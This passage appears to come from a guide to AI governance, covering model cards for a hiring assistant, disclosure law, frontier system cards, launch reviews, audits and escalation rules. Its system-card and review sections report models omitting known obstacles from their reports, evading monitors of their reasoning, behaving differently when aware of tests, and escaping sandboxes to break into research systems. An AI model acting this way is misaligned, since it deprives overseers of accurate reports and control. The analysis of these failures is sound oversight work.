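| Intended use | Ranks English-language applications for office jobs in the US, for recruiters who then read them. Not for promotion, redundancy or automatic rejection |
| Factors | Sex, race, age, career gaps, scanned or typed résumé. Disability is relevant but untested, because too few applicants disclosed one |
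| Metrics | Share of suitable applicants rejected, and impact ratio, both at a cut-off score of 60, which most customers use |
| Evaluation data | 2,500 applications to four employers, none of them used in training. Two recruiters judged each one, and found 1,000 applicants suitable |
| Training data | 60,000 applications to three employers, with recruiters' decisions. The laboratory has not disclosed what it trained the language model on |
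| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination of groups, with confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | The ranking affects who gets a job, and may repeat past recruiters' biases. Steps taken to reduce this |
| Caveats and recommendations | No test yet on nurses who trained abroad. Retest after any change of language model |

Some of these entries require judgement. Under "factors", Mitchell and colleagues ask the developer to list everything likely to affect performance, then everything it tested, and to explain any difference between the lists. An honest developer would therefore state on the card that it did not test the effect of disability. Under "metrics", they ask the developer to state which cut-off it used and why, and suggest that a digital card include a slider to show the results at other cut-offs. The slider would help an employer who reads only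 the top 20 applications.

The quantitative analyses are the most important part of the card. Suppose the assistant rejects 100 of the 1,000 suitable applicants in the test. A card that reported only this would give an error rate of 10%, which a buyer might well accept. The breakdown is less reassuring:

| Suitable applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 400 | 28 | 7% |
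| Women under 40 | 350 | 28 | 8% |
| Men 40 and over | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Women 40 and over | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The assistant rejects almost a third of suitable women aged 40 and over. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 24% to 42%. Separate error rates by sex and age would show only part of the problem, at 7% for men and 13% for women, and 7% for younger applicants and 18% for older ones. New York's audit would not show the rate for older women either, because it does not cover age.

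Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combined groups, such as Black women, with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were White and the Black factory workers were men.

A card can have excellent tables and still be useless if its statement of intended use is vague. Suppose the entry reads "supports better talent decisions". An employer who wants to rank internal candidates for promotion, or choose staff for redundancy, can't tell whether the developer considered that use or whether the error rates apply to it. The version in the table above excludes both uses. Mitchell and colleagues compare such exclusions to warning labels on food and toys, and give equally specific examples, such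 as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). *AI Data Development* (2025), a scoring scheme for dataset documentation, gives one point for a clear statement of purpose, none for a vague one, and minus one for none at all.

### What the law requires developers to hand over

The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and sets different documentation duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 11 covers high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The developer must write a technical file before putting such a system on the market, and keep it up to date afterwards. An annex lists what the file must contain, including the intended purpose, the design choices, datasheets on the training data where relevant, the measures for human oversight,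 signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The act originally applied the high-risk duties to hiring software from August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, possibly until December 2027, so a developer needs to check which date now applies.

The technical file is for regulators and official assessors. Employers get a shorter document, the instructions for use under Article 13, which cover the system's capabilities, its limits and how a person should oversee it.

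Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and to give companies that build on the models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those who release free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose what the act calls systemic risk.

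From January 2027, Colorado requires developers of hiring software to give each employer that deploys it a description of the software's uses, limits and training data. Developers must also tell the employer if they have withheld information that it needs for its notices to applicants. They must keep version identifiers, change logs and update notices for at least three years. They can announce updates in public release notes only if they also alert each employer directly.

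The Colorado General Assembly did not include test results in its list of required disclosures. A developer must disclose "known limitations", so one that has measured the 32% error rate would presumably have to mention it. But a developer that never broke its results down by age would not know of this limitation and so would not have to disclose it. This seems a serious weakness, because developers can disclose less by testing less. The duty to describe the training data also applies only "to the extent known". A laboratory that sells a general-purpose language model may not count as a developer under the act, since the definition covers components meant for use in consequential decisions. The hiring company may therefore have little to pass on about the model's training data unless its contract with the laboratory requires more.

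Colorado law gives developers a reason to be precise about intended use. If a rejected applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the developer is liable only to the extent that the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A model card that says the software "supports better talent decisions" could arguably cover redundancies, while one that says it "ranks applications for office jobs" does not. A narrow card would not protect a developer whose sales staff had promoted the software for redundancies, because the law also counts marketing.

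### How complete is the documentation?

The largest study of model cards is now mainly of historical interest. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Fewer than half of its roughly 75,000 models had a card, although those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each of the 32,111 cards contained:

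| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote most about how they had built the model and much less about how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all cards, and the figures were usually averages over the whole test set. Of the sections on intended use, 8.1% mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

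Many of the developers on Hugging Face in 2022 were hobbyists or researchers giving models away, so we can infer little from these figures about a company that sells hiring software to large employers. A keyword search also doesn't measure the quality of a section. A single relevant word could be enough for a section to count, so if anything, the documentation was worse than these figures indicate.

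A newer survey, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), found a different imbalance in the documentation of public datasets. The sections on uses were the most complete, followed by those on why the creators had made the dataset. The sections on how they had collected and processed the data were the least complete, and often the researchers found no information about these stages. This gap is a problem for a hiring tool because biased ratings from past managers would enter the training data during collection, and a reader who knows only what the data are for would have no reason to suspect it.

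### A system card in late 2026

The leading AI laboratories publish far longer documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the day the company released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. It covers the training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, their dangerous capabilities, the safeguards and possible misuse. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the part on biology alone takes up 16 pages.

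OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol includes many unflattering findings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main findings. Both models reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own risk scale. They were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and adjusted them. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

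OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or knowing it was in a test, than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, so readers have less reason to trust the card's other results, even if testers reported every score accurately. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time and thinks later versions of Astra will always be aware of them unless OpenAI changes its approach. The finding doesn't establish that, since it compares only two models. But OpenAI had already conceded part of the point in September, when it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

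Anyone with an account can test the released model and compare the new model card with the old one, but outsiders can't rerun some of the tests in the card. For one of these, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and tested whether the model could predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Keeping the results private makes sense, because a model might have seen published ones in training. With 21 results, each one is worth almost five percentage points of the score.

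Outsiders can check more if the developer gives them special access. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release, some with safeguards switched off. In one test, SecureBio asks models for help evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate filters that normally block such requests refused only 2.1% of them. Earlier models without those filters had refused them all. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The public could not have found this fault, because the versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout.

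For the company that makes the hiring assistant, a laboratory's system card is a starting point at best. A refusal rate for biology questions does not show how the model ranks older women. Even a hiring test by the laboratory would not include the company's own instructions, filters and training data, so the company has to test the assistant itself.

### Does documentation create accountability?

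The usual argument for model documentation is that it lets others hold developers to the limits they have stated for their models. This works only if the documentation is accurate, someone is able to assess it, and developers face consequences when it is poor.

The accuracy of model documentation depends mostly on who writes it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's reliability depends on the integrity of its creators, and that standardization is unlikely to prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They also recommend outside audits. Gebru and colleagues likewise do not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains. A developer also has a reason to write less than it knows, because a sentence about older women in a model card could become evidence in a lawsuit.

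Readers who can judge the content of model documentation are hard to find. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than those people. In Colorado, a rejected applicant has a right to the employer's notice but not to the developer's documentation. The employer receives the documentation, but a personnel manager may not notice that a table of error rates has no row for age. The best-placed reader is probably a large customer with its own technical staff, which can ask for the missing row before signing a contract.

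Developers in Colorado face weak consequences for breaching the documentation duties, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, a developer generally has 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 budget year, legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The threat of a discrimination suit is probably a stronger incentive, because the court must divide fault between developer and employer, and a developer that failed to mention a known limitation would struggle to blame the employer.

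All three conditions held in SecureBio's test. An independent tester produced the finding, OpenAI's staff could judge it, and they changed the model before release. But all of this happened before OpenAI published the card, which reports the outcome, and it depended on access that OpenAI had chosen to give.

Another argument for documentation is that writing it makes a team look for faults, even if no outsider reads it. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. For the same reason, they do not want the datasheet automated. In the hiring example, an engineer can't fill in the row for women aged 40 and over without running the test.

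Mitchell and colleagues describe the case of Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users noticed, and a later version treated such comments more fairly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a routine model card could have helped the team find the problem sooner, which is plausible but speculative. Neither they nor Gebru and colleagues measured whether teams that write these documents find more faults than teams that don't.

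The defence also fails if people can fill in the fields without looking at the model. About 85% of the environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found were standard text from model-building software. In an experiment, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately relative to similar models. Users evidently liked having the cards, but the developers did not have to re-examine their models.

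## Safety review before launch

Safety reviewers decide whether to launch a product. Their power to stop a launch or attach conditions to it sets a safety review apart from the other governance tasks, such as model documentation, because a developer can write an honest model card for a product that it should never have released.

Much of what companies call review is actually a test, an audit or advice. A test produces a result, such as the finding that the hiring assistant wrongly rejects 32% of suitable women aged 40 and over. An audit compares results or practices with a standard, such as the four-fifths rule. Advice is an opinion that the product team may ignore. If a lawyer warns the product manager that 32% is too high, and the manager launches anyway, the company has had a test and advice but no review.

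The easiest way to tell whether a company's review board can block a launch or only give advice is to check whether launches go ahead when the reviewers say no and the product team disagrees.

### From intake form to record

For the hiring assistant, the record of a review might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intake form | Ranks job applicants. Recruiters see the ranking before they read any application. Uses a licensed language model |
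| Risk tier | High, because the ranking affects who gets a job |
| Evidence | Bias audit and model card for version 3.2. Wrongly rejects 32% of suitable women aged 40 and over, and 10% of all suitable applicants |
| Conditions | English-language applications for office jobs only. Repeat the test on the first 5,000 real applications |
| Decision | 2 November: refused. 23 November: version 3.3 approved with the conditions above, after the error rate for older women fell to 11% |
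| Dissent | One reviewer wanted a trial with three employers first |
| New review | After a change of language model, a new type of job, or an error rate above 15% in any group |

Microsoft's process has similar steps, and its use of factual questions at intake seems wise. A product manager who wants to launch has a reason to answer no to "Is this high-risk?", but for a hiring tool would have to lie to answer no to "Does the output affect who gets a job?"

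The answers then determine how closely reviewers examine a product. Microsoft reviews about 48 generative AI products and features a week, too many for any panel to study in depth. In its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI developers describe their own practices, the company separates sensitive uses, which get extra scrutiny, from restricted uses, which its Office of Responsible AI has already limited. The reviews also cover outside models, including every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

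The evidence should match the ways the product could fail. Microsoft describes how it prepared Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites. The team identified loss of privacy and prompt injection as the main dangers. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page to take control of the AI. The team staged realistic attacks, added several layers of protection and launched the feature as a preview, with user controls and a way to collect feedback.

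Safety reviewers may approve a launch on conditions, and a preview is a typical one. Conditions that a team must meet before launch are easier to enforce than later ones. Once 200 employers depend on a hiring assistant, a reviewer who learns that the team never ran a promised test would have to take a working product away from customers, which is much harder than withholding a new one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Any company could keep a similar list of conditions, and people who weren't at the meeting could use it to tell when to reconsider the decision.

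Some products change too often for one review to be enough. IT Brief UK reported that Microsoft now wants more continuous oversight of AI agents, whose risks can change as they interact with users and other systems. Microsoft has also reorganized its internal standard around models, platform services and applications, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). In principle, a company that reviews each layer separately can replace one without reviewing everything again, although some faults appear only when the layers work together.

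### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Frontier laboratories, which build the most capable general-purpose models, base their reviews on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

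The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds three risk tiers for several kinds of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, a first-tier model gives little advantage over a search engine, a second-tier model could help a novice make a known weapon, and a third-tier model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs tests that are easy to repeat, each with a score fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company also looks at evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. It treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has sometimes assumed that a model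 had crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

The tiers cover disasters, such as an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They don't measure bias, so a model in the lowest tier for every type of disaster could still rank older women last.

With a threshold, a launch normally goes ahead unless a test gives a worrying result. A safety case reverses the burden of proof: the developer has to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name three arguments that developers typically use:

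- **Inability:** the model cannot do the harmful thing.
- **Control:** the model could do it, but the safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

Inability is the simplest of these arguments to test, but it fails as models improve. OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to find serious security flaws, so it has to rely on control and alignment. Both are harder to establish, and evaluation awareness like what OpenAI found in Astra weakens any evidence of alignment from tests.

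OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

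### OpenAI's reviews in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages in the life of a model. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
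| Staff use | Employees in their ordinary work, where the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Before its staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before release, it runs further safety tests and reviews the alerts from staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

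OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A review before public release would not have covered this model, and a review before staff use would have come too late because the model was still in research.

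This is a basic limit of launch reviews, and it is why OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during research. Those safeguards can fail too. On 20 September, another research model exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now stops such jobs automatically and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

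Some evidence suggests that these reviews can stop a launch. OpenAI has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that did not yet meet its safety standards, and it acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. Withholding a finished model is expensive, so a company that only wanted to appear to review its models would be unlikely to do it. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and on the day it appeared, EconoTimes also reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments.

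### What laboratories have promised

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

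Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and words such as "severe" often had no measurable meaning. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An outsider reading such a framework can't tell whether the company's review is binding or only advisory.

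Governance had the widest gap between the best practice (75%) and the median (20%). The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These seem the easiest faults to fix, since a company can appoint a risk officer without any scientific advance.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a careless company with a precise document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their own judgement. Their standard came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and the scores predate OpenAI's 2026 rules. These limitations don't easily explain the finding about vetoes, though, because a company needs only one sentence to say who can stop a launch.

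California's law may give companies a reason to leave that sentence out, because a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Similarly, a developer in Colorado can have less to disclose if it tests less.

### Checking the reviewers

Internal auditors could check whether a company's safety reviews work. They would report to the board, so they would not depend on the managers who want to launch the product. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, the technical systems around it, and the company's governance.

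At the company that makes the hiring assistant, a governance audit might take 20 launches from the past year and check whether each has a record, whether the team met its conditions, and how often an executive overruled a refusal. Gomez and colleagues rate such audits as inexpensive and unlikely to delay releases. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and soon become outdated. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit might examine only one release in three.

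*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits by outsiders with access to confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading laboratories and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

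Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which may happen within days or weeks. They also want a new release or serious incident to trigger another review. New York City's bias audits, by comparison, stay valid for a year. To protect auditors' independence, the group recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. It also calls for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

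OpenAI has started something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, including staff from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. These staff know the work well, but their organisations may also gain from more demand for it. Both papers are proposals, and most of the support for them comes from other industries, where audits are routine.

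### Model validation in banks

Banks have had rules of this kind for much longer. They use statistical models for decisions such as how much to lend, and someone normally validates a model before its first use. US regulators issued guidance on this in 2011, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced its replacement in April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* centres on "effective challenge", which means that the people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticize it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. This is also a good test for a safety reviewer. An expert can still fail it. For example, an outside academic may have no influence over the launch date, and the head of engineering wants her own product to succeed.

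The regulators allow a bank to use a model before validation in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Openly making an exception like this seems better than rushing a review that finds nothing.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but conventional AI models remain covered. The hiring assistant runs on a language model, so a bank that bought it would have to work out suitable controls from its general risk management practices. The OCC, another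 bank regulator, says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### A small update with wide effects

Suppose an engineer adds one sentence to the hiring assistant's instructions: "Prefer applicants who can start soon." The change takes a minute and requires no retraining. When the engineer reruns the 2,500 test applications, 150 applicants rise above the cut-off and 150 fall below it. The overall selection rate stays the same, but 300 applicants (12%) get a different result. Many of those who fell below the cut-off probably have jobs and must give notice.

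If the company requires a new review only for large changes to the software, it will miss this one. It should instead measure how far the results have moved. A language model can rank the same application differently on different days, so the engineer should first run the old version twice. If 2% of applicants cross the cut-off without any update, then 12% crossing after the update is clearly an effect of the new sentence. She should also check whether the changes fall mainly on one group, and test some chat conversations, which the sentence could also affect.

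OpenAI has looser triggers. For models under the EU's AI Act, it updates its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. It says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model. But a developer often can't know whether a change is material until it has tested the new version. Running a light test on every update, and a full review on any that change the results, would solve most of this problem.

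### A reviewer who works for the launch executive

Suppose the reviewer reports to the head of product, who sets her salary and has promised customers a launch on 1 December. She has formal authority to block the launch, but using it would mean telling her manager to break that promise. She may well approve the launch instead, on a condition that doesn't have to be met until January.

OpenAI's arrangement raises a similar question at a higher level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI states that its leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The group therefore only advises, and the leadership that decides is also responsible for the company's commercial success. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and how well the review works depends largely on how closely that committee examines them.

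US bank regulators recognize the conflict of interest between those who develop models and those who validate them, but they say the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness rather than on the organisation chart. This is only partly convincing. A fully independent reviewer who didn't understand the product would be useless, but reporting lines matter a great deal when a rigorous reviewer finds something unwelcome.

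In a company of 15 people, everyone may report to the founder, so safety reviewers can't be fully independent. A simple remedy is to require written reasons, copied to the board, whenever an executive overrules a reviewer's refusal to approve a launch. The executive can still launch, but the board can see how often this happens.

### Should reviewers be able to stop a launch?

The case for giving reviewers a veto is that the product team gains from an early launch while other people bear much of the risk. If the hiring assistant assessed 1,000 suitable women aged 40 and over each week, it would wrongly reject 320 of them at an error rate of 32% and 110 at 11%. Each week that the faulty version ran, 210 more women would lose their chance of an interview. They would have no say in the launch date, and few would find out why they weren't interviewed.

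Critics reply that reviewers often don't know the product. A reviewer who has never watched a recruiter at work may demand another on-screen warning and miss that recruiters read only the top 20 applications. Delay can also hurt the people the review is supposed to protect. If human recruiters currently reject 40% of suitable older women, even the faulty version would be an improvement, and about 240 of these women would miss out on an interview because of a three-week delay. A slow review also tempts teams to describe a new product as a minor update.

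No study seems to compare similar companies with and without a veto, so the choice depends on judgement. The comparison with human recruiters is a fair point, but the product team should have to support it with figures, and reviewers can insist on those figures only if they have the power to block a launch. This favours a veto for products that influence consequential decisions and a quick check for most others.

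The objection about knowledge is easier to address, because an engineer from the product team can attend the review and answer questions without having a vote. A deadline, such as ten working days after the reviewers receive complete evidence, would limit the delay. If they miss it, the case should go to someone more senior, because automatic approval would give teams a reason to submit their hardest cases when the reviewers are busiest.

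## Escalation policies

People use the word "escalation" for two ways of handling individual problems after launch, and the two need different rules. In case escalation, the AI passes a conversation or decision to a person, for example when an applicant asks the hiring assistant for something it can't give. In concern escalation, a member of staff passes a worry or an incident to someone who can act on it, for example when an engineer notices that the ranking looks wrong.

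Either kind of rule has five parts:

| Part | Case escalation | Concern escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An applicant asks for extra time in a test because of a disability | A support agent sees the same complaint about the ranking three times |
| Recipient | A named recruiter, or her deputy | The developer's on-call engineer |
| Deadline | One working day | One hour |
| Authority | Can grant the extra time | Can switch off the ranking |
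| Record | The request, the answer and who gave it | The complaints, the decision and the reasons |

When writing an escalation policy, it is easy to overlook whether the person who receives a case has the authority to resolve it. If a recruiter has to ask the legal department before she can grant an applicant extra time, the applicant still has no answer even after the case has reached her.

### When a case should go to a person

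The usual starting point is a rule from C. K. Chow, who in the 1950s studied machines that read printed characters. A machine could name a character or reject it, leaving it for a person to read. Chow showed that the machine should reject a character when the chance of misreading it is greater than the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

Chow gave every rejection a fixed cost, so the person's own mistakes don't appear in the rule. To include them, suppose the model errs with probability p, a person errs with probability r, an error costs L, and a person's time costs h. If the model acts alone, the expected cost is pL. If it escalates, the expected cost is rL + h. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

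p > r + h/L

Suppose recruiters get 2% of applicants' questions wrong and each question takes $5 of their time. If a wrong answer costs $100, the assistant should escalate when its chance of error is above 7%. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The threshold never falls below 2%, however costly the error, because below that the recruiter is more likely to be wrong than the assistant.

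The rule can save a lot of money. Suppose 1,000 applicants each ask one question, and each wrong answer costs $100. The assistant has a 1% chance of error on 900 of the questions and a 20% chance on the other 100. If it answers everything, the expected cost is $2,900. If recruiters answer everything, the cost is $7,000, or $7 per question. If the assistant passes only the 100 hard questions to recruiters, the expected cost is $1,600.

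### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If 15% of the answers with a stated 3% chance of error are actually wrong, the assistant will keep answering at an expected cost of $15 a question when sending it to a recruiter would cost $7.

Someone also has to know how much harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong answer about extra time may lose the applicant a job without harming the employer. A company that counts only its own losses will set L, the loss from a wrong answer, too low and escalate too few cases.

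The third assumption is that a person is available. If the recruiter takes two days to reply and the applicant misses the test, the delay is one of the harms of escalating. Recruiters in a hurry also make more mistakes, which raises r.

Researchers have developed two ways to relax these assumptions. One is selective prediction, in which the developer sets an acceptable error rate instead of deciding how harmful each error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to make an image classifier decline enough cases to keep its error rate below that limit with high probability. This helps when people can't agree on how harmful a wrong answer is, but it doesn't establish that a person would do better on the declined cases.

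Learning to defer deals with that problem by training the model on people's decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it hands over the cases that people handle better. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed versions of it. Suppose the assistant gets 25% of questions about foreign nursing qualifications wrong, an ordinary recruiter gets 30% wrong and a specialist gets 8% wrong. With h at $5 and L at $100, the assistant should send these questions to the specialist if there is one and answer them itself if not. An error rate of 25% may also be a reason not to offer answers on the subject.

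A developer can also put a second model between the first one and the recruiter. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested several such pairs. In one test, the first model escalated 26% of decisions to a larger one, and the pair matched the larger model's accuracy of 94.2% at about two thirds of its cost. But when Kev-9B was the first model, it escalated 56% of its decisions, and the pair cost 8% more than using the second model alone and was no more accurate.

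### Do language models know when to defer?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans, spotting toxic comments and predicting hotel cancellations. They gave each model a case and told it how often a simple statistical rule was right about similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

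Every model escalated less often when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted escalation rate was still above half at 100% accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how serious an error would be. But a developer that replaced one model with another could greatly change how many cases reach a person without meaning to.

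The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and used each model's escalations to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Instructions helped some models. In another test, the researchers told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76% with this instruction, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved unless it had both the instruction and time to reason. After the researchers trained it to write out the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even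 on a type of task absent from its training. But when it wasn't told how accurate its answers were likely to be, it made up figures, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

The best models of late 2026 may well do better than these eight, but a developer doesn't need to rely on a model's judgement of itself. The developer can have recruiters mark 1,000 of the assistant's answers, work out the error rate for each type of question, and write the thresholds into the software.

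### Triggers that ignore confidence

The formula compares the model with a person doing the same task. Sometimes a person is needed to do a different task, and then the model's confidence in its answer is irrelevant.

A hiring assistant's escalation policy should send the following four kinds of messages to a person, even if the assistant has an excellent reply ready. An applicant who asks for a person may want someone who can make an exception, and in some places the law entitles her to human review. A legal complaint can start a deadline, and someone has to preserve the records. If an applicant mentions suicide, a person may be able to contact somebody who knows her. If an applicant threatens to shoot the recruiter, a person can warn the recruiter and call the police.

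The software still has to detect these cases, and it will miss some. A button marked "talk to a person" solves the problem for direct requests. For self-harm and violence, the developer has to choose how sensitive to make the detector, and chatbot makers have been revising that choice.

### Crises and police referrals

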